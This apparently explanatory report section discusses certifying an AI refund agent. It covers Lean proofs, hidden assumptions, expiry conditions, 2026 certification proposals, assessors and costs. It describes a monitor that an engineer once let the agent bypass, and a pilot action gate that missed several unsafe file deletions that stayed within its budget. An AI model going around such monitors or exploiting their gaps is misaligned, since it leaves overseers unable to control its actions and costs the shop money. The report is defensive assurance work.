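| Permitted use | Refunds to the shop's British customers, with up to 300 unapproved refunds a month. Emails are outside the scope |
| Threat model | Customers may lie, open many accounts and plant instructions. The model may propose anything. Managers and administrators are honest |
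| Properties proven | Every refund above £200 uses up its own approval. Unapproved refunds stay within £200 per customer in 30 days and £1,000 a day in total |
| Assumptions and axioms | The shop never reuses an approval number. Payment, log entry and use of the approval happen in one step. Lean's standard axioms |
| Mediation | One key can pay refunds, and only the payment service holds it. Staff compare the log with the provider's statement every day |
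| Observation | Tests of the code that reads amounts, currencies and order numbers. A list of everyone who can write to the approval database |
| Test results | Comparison of the production monitor with its Lean model. Attacks by outside testers, with the time they spent and the access they had |
| Sufficiency argument | The assurance case, with the management's limits of £10,000 a year for ordinary customers and £10,000 for a single attack |
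| Residual risk | About £5,400 a year from ordinary customers, and probably no more than £8,000. At most £8,000 from one attack if the Monday review catches it |
| Operating evidence | Six months of recomputed decisions. One outage, on 14 May, when an engineer let the agent bypass the monitor |
| Named doubts | A manager may approve false refunds for a friend. The testers had no insider's help |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier after one of the changes set out below |

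A vendor would rather leave out some of these entries. The 14 May entry is embarrassing, but it shows a buyer how the vendor behaves in an emergency. The assumption that managers are honest means the evidence does not cover fraud involving dishonest managers, so it belongs beside the proven properties, not in an appendix.

The limit on volume affects the result. If the shop grew to 600 small refunds a month, the same 3% error rate would cost about £10,800 a year. The claim about ordinary customers would then fail, even if the code stayed the same.

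The certificate doesn't cover emails because they need different evidence, such as how the system labels data and who approved each release. A vendor could get a certificate for refunds first and add emails later, as long as nobody advertises the result as a certificate for the whole agent.

### Where assumptions hide

The entry on assumptions is the hardest to check for completeness. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. A careless or dishonest vendor could add the axiom "every refund has an approval" and then prove the refund theorem in one line.

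Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem uses. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, makes this list part of what counts as a valid certificate. For the refund theorem, the result might be, in simplified form:

```
#print axioms large_refunds_have_own_approval
  propext, Quot.sound, approval_numbers_never_reused
```

The first two are among Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematics in Lean relies on. The last is the shop's own assumption. Koomullil sorts assumptions into four tiers: the standard axioms, mathematics not yet formalised in the project, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by people or AI models. Judgements such as "this model correctly detects contradictions" can never become theorems. Of the paper's 46 checked statements, 17 use no axioms.

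But the list contains only axioms, and a proof can also depend on assumptions elsewhere. The refund theorem's statement includes the premise that the shop starts with no refunds paid, and an assessor will see it only by reading the statement. The assumption that payment and log entry happen in one step is harder to find, because it is built into the definition of the transition. DCSSI asks vendors for a written account of such implicit assumptions. Koomullil also concedes that a theorem with no axioms may still be about the wrong property.

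Assumptions can also contradict one another. Any property can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so such a proof shows nothing about the agent. DCSSI therefore has evaluators examine whether the assumptions are consistent. One practical test is to require the vendor to produce an example run that satisfies every assumption and in which the monitor pays a £240 refund. Another is to delete the approval check from the model and confirm that the proof fails, because a proof that still succeeds does not depend on the check.

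### What ends the certificate's validity

A certificate made up of separate items doesn't have to lapse all at once. Different changes affect different parts of it:

| Change | Refund theorem | Mediation and observation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Unaffected | Unaffected | Test again |
| New tool | Check whether it adds an action that the proof omits | Check its keys and data | Repeat the hazard analysis |
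| Limit per customer raised from £200 to £300 | Run the proof again | Unaffected | Recalculate the losses |
| New version of the monitor | Run the proof and the comparison tests again | Check hashes and connections | Usually unaffected |
| Payment provider changes its data format | Unaffected | Test the connecting code again | Unaffected if those tests pass |
| Somebody publishes a complaint that always works | Unaffected | Unaffected | Doubtful until the shop responds |

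The first row matters most in practice, because vendors replace models often. The refund theorem does not depend on any assumption about the model, so it still holds after a replacement. The £8,000 bound on a single attack also still holds, because it follows from the daily limit and the Monday review.

The estimate for ordinary customers does not carry over to a new model, because it came from refunds that the old model proposed. A new model may accept more of customers' claims. If it paid undeserved refunds twice as often, at a rate of 6%, the expected loss would be £10,800 a year, above the management's limit, even though every one of those refunds would comply with the policy.

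At 300 small refunds a month, collecting a new sample of 800 takes almost three months. A vendor that changes its model every month would replace each model before the sample was complete. The shop could instead test each new model on a fixed set of old complaints that staff have already found to be true or false. The set would have to include complaints that the old model refused, because the new one might accept them. The test would take an afternoon, but it wouldn't show how customers would respond to what the new model writes.

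A fixed expiry date is useful even if nobody changes the system, because customers change and fraudsters learn new methods, and a year-old hazard analysis may not cover either.

### Two proposals from 2026

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a Trust Certificate for agents in regulated industries. It contains the agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and degree of autonomy, along with test scenarios, results, a verdict, a date and a signature. The signature ties the certificate to one version of the code, one model, and one version of the ontology (a formal description of the industry's concepts and rules). Changing any of the three voids the whole certificate.

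This is the safest rule for evidence from testing the complete agent, as theirs does. It would be wasteful for the refund agent, because a new model would void the proof as well as the fraud estimate. A certificate with separately dated items would avoid that but would be harder for a buyer to read.

The verdict is a bigger problem because it depends on an average. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios is approved for use, one that passes 80–95% needs a human decision, and anything lower is rejected. In a set of 1,000 scenarios, an agent could pay 50 unapproved refunds and still be approved. An average makes sense for the quality of answers, but one confirmed violation of a rule that the monitor is supposed to enforce without exception should be enough to fail the agent.

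The pilot study tested only how to generate the scenarios. Tuan and Sanyal had Claude Sonnet 4 write 1,800 scenarios by four methods and checked how many of 125 regulatory requirements they covered. The best method, which used the ontology, covered 48.3%. A plain prompt covered about 41%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Combining invented user types with categories of scenario covered 33.1%. The proposed certificate requires 95%.

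The researchers also tested how many of 25 planted faults the scenarios exposed. The ontology method exposed the fewest, at 40%, and the best method exposed 57%. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 2.5 wrote the scenarios instead of Claude, the ontology method exposed 51% and 56%. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate, and the component that would block uncertified agents exists only as a design. The pilot did not test expiry or version binding. Tuan and Sanyal report these limits and disclose that Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.

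Koomullil proposes something much smaller in scale, an "assurance card" for every response or action of an AI system. The card includes whether an action met its preconditions, which checks are missing, hashes of the model and prompt, and an expiry time. Each application applies its own policy to the card. In an illustrative policy for agents' actions, a card may be at most one hour old. The card is written in Lean but is not yet part of the compiled software. Its built-in consistency check does not cover the expiry time, so the application has to check that itself.

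The relevant pilot tested the gate for agents' actions, not the card. Koomullil found that the agent, which ran on GPT-5, almost never followed planted instructions, so there was little for the gate to block. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe file operations directly into the runs. The gate blocked 12 of them (67%), while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The gate blocked none of six legitimate operations that delete or change files. The target, set in advance, was to block 95% of the unsafe operations, so Koomullil records the result as a failure.

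Five of the six misses were deletions within the policy's budget of five, and the gate blocked the sixth deletion. The other miss was the move of a recently changed file, for which the policy had no age rule. Koomullil argues that the gate worked correctly and the rules were incomplete. That is a fair assessment of the gate, but the deleted files would still be gone. This is the same failure as the £199 coffee grinders, and it occurred even though the experiment's theorem about safe actions used no axioms.

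For the refund agent, a card for each payment would add little to a log that an auditor can recompute. A card would be more useful where another company has to decide immediately whether to accept an agent's action.

### Who could assess the agent

The assessor needs two kinds of expertise that one person rarely has. The first is in formal methods, to read a theorem in Lean and notice a missing property or a contradictory premise. The second is in security testing, to find the reporting tool's key, write a complaint that misleads the model, and recognise an approval database that too many people can edit. Formal-methods specialists might miss the key, and ordinary security testers might accept a theorem that establishes almost nothing. The certificate should therefore name who checked each item and what access they had.

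In Common Criteria, the vendor pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient, but a national certification body supervises the laboratory and decides whether to issue the certificate. This separates the roles more than AIUC-1 does, where one company fills most of them, but it doesn't remove all pressure. DCSSI allowed the French certification body to overrule a laboratory and accept a less complete formal model. The body could also take the vendor's costs into account if the vendor promised to do better in the next evaluation. A buyer should be able to see when this has happened.

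The 737 MAX is a warning about a more extreme arrangement, in which the US aviation authority delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, partly because Boeing had expertise that the authority lacked. An agent vendor that employs most of the people who understand its proofs could likewise end up doing much of its own certification.

An assessor's mistake may cost money to people who have no contract with the assessor. In the best-known precedent, TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier has no general duty to inspect products or make unannounced visits, but must act on signs that a product may not comply. It left the conditions of liability to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

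An itemised certificate would make such disputes easier to settle. If the assessor had confirmed, without examining the reporting tool, that only one key could pay refunds, the shop would have a strong complaint. Its complaint would be weak if a fraudster used a trick that the assessor had listed in the certificate as a doubt. The contract should also specify whether insurers and customers may rely on the certificate, and how much insurance the assessor carries.

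### What it would cost

High-assurance evaluation has required a lot of money and labor. In the 1990s, some vendors reported spending between $1 million and $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4, which involves no formal proof. The proof of seL4 took about 1.3 person-years per thousand lines of code. At that rate, proving a thousand-line monitor would take one person more than a year. More recent work has taken less labor. Torlak, for example, spent 505 hours on proofs for Cedar, or roughly three months of full-time work.

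Checking a finished proof takes almost no time. Koomullil reports that listing the axioms behind a certificate takes less than a second. Producing all the evidence for one response could cost 5–20 times as much as the response, though this is a rough estimate. Most of the assessor's bill would be for people to examine keys, attack the agent and argue about the hazard analysis.

The assessment of FIOR's gateway took under six months and did not examine whether the gateway's decisions were right. Brundage and colleagues expect even their lowest level of audit to cost at least $300,000. The shop pays out £180,000 a year in small refunds, so it could not justify paying for such an audit alone. A vendor with 1,000 similar customers could spread the cost of a £500,000 evaluation across them at £500 each, plus the cost of checking each customer's installation.

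### Does certification freeze the system?

A common objection to certification is that it rewards vendors for not updating their software. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product and may last five years. If somebody finds a security hole after a month, the customer has to choose between a certified version with the hole and a repaired version without a certificate. Agents change faster than most software, so this problem would be worse for them.

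The usual reply is that only the small monitor has to stay the same. Suppose a vendor changes the prompt every week, the model every month, the policy four times a year, the tools twice a year and the monitor once a year. Of those 71 yearly changes, only the seven to the policy, tools and monitor can affect the refund theorem. The other 64 need new tests of the agent's behaviour, but nobody has to reopen the proof.

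Common Criteria already has a procedure for this kind of structure. A bank's payment application, for example, can build on the earlier evaluation of the smart-card chip underneath it. atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a presentation by an evaluation company, lists what the assessor of the combined product must still examine:

- The application meets the requirements that the chip places on it.
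- The evaluated version of the application is installed on the evaluated version of the chip.
- The combined product passes its functional tests.
- No weakness in the combined product is exploitable in its intended environment.

For refunds, the monitor would correspond to the chip, and each shop's policy, keys and database connections would correspond to the application. The vendor would pay for the expensive evaluation once. Each shop would need a smaller one, which would still have to cover the mistakes shops are most likely to make, such as giving a key too many permissions.

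The reply works less well for the software beneath the monitor. Operating systems need urgent security patches, and a patch changes the trusted computing base. The certificate could set out a procedure in advance, under which the vendor would install the patch at once, rerun the proofs and tests automatically, and give the assessor 30 days to review the results. During those 30 days the shop would rely on an incomplete check, which is a smaller risk than leaving a known vulnerability unpatched.

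A stable monitor also doesn't help with the 64 changes to the model and prompt. Any of them could make the agent easier to deceive, and the proven limits would cap the damage from a single attack but wouldn't keep the yearly loss below £10,000. To change models every month and keep the £10,000 limit certified, a vendor would need a standing set of test complaints, staff who keep investigating real refunds, and a way to return to the previous model when the error rate rises.
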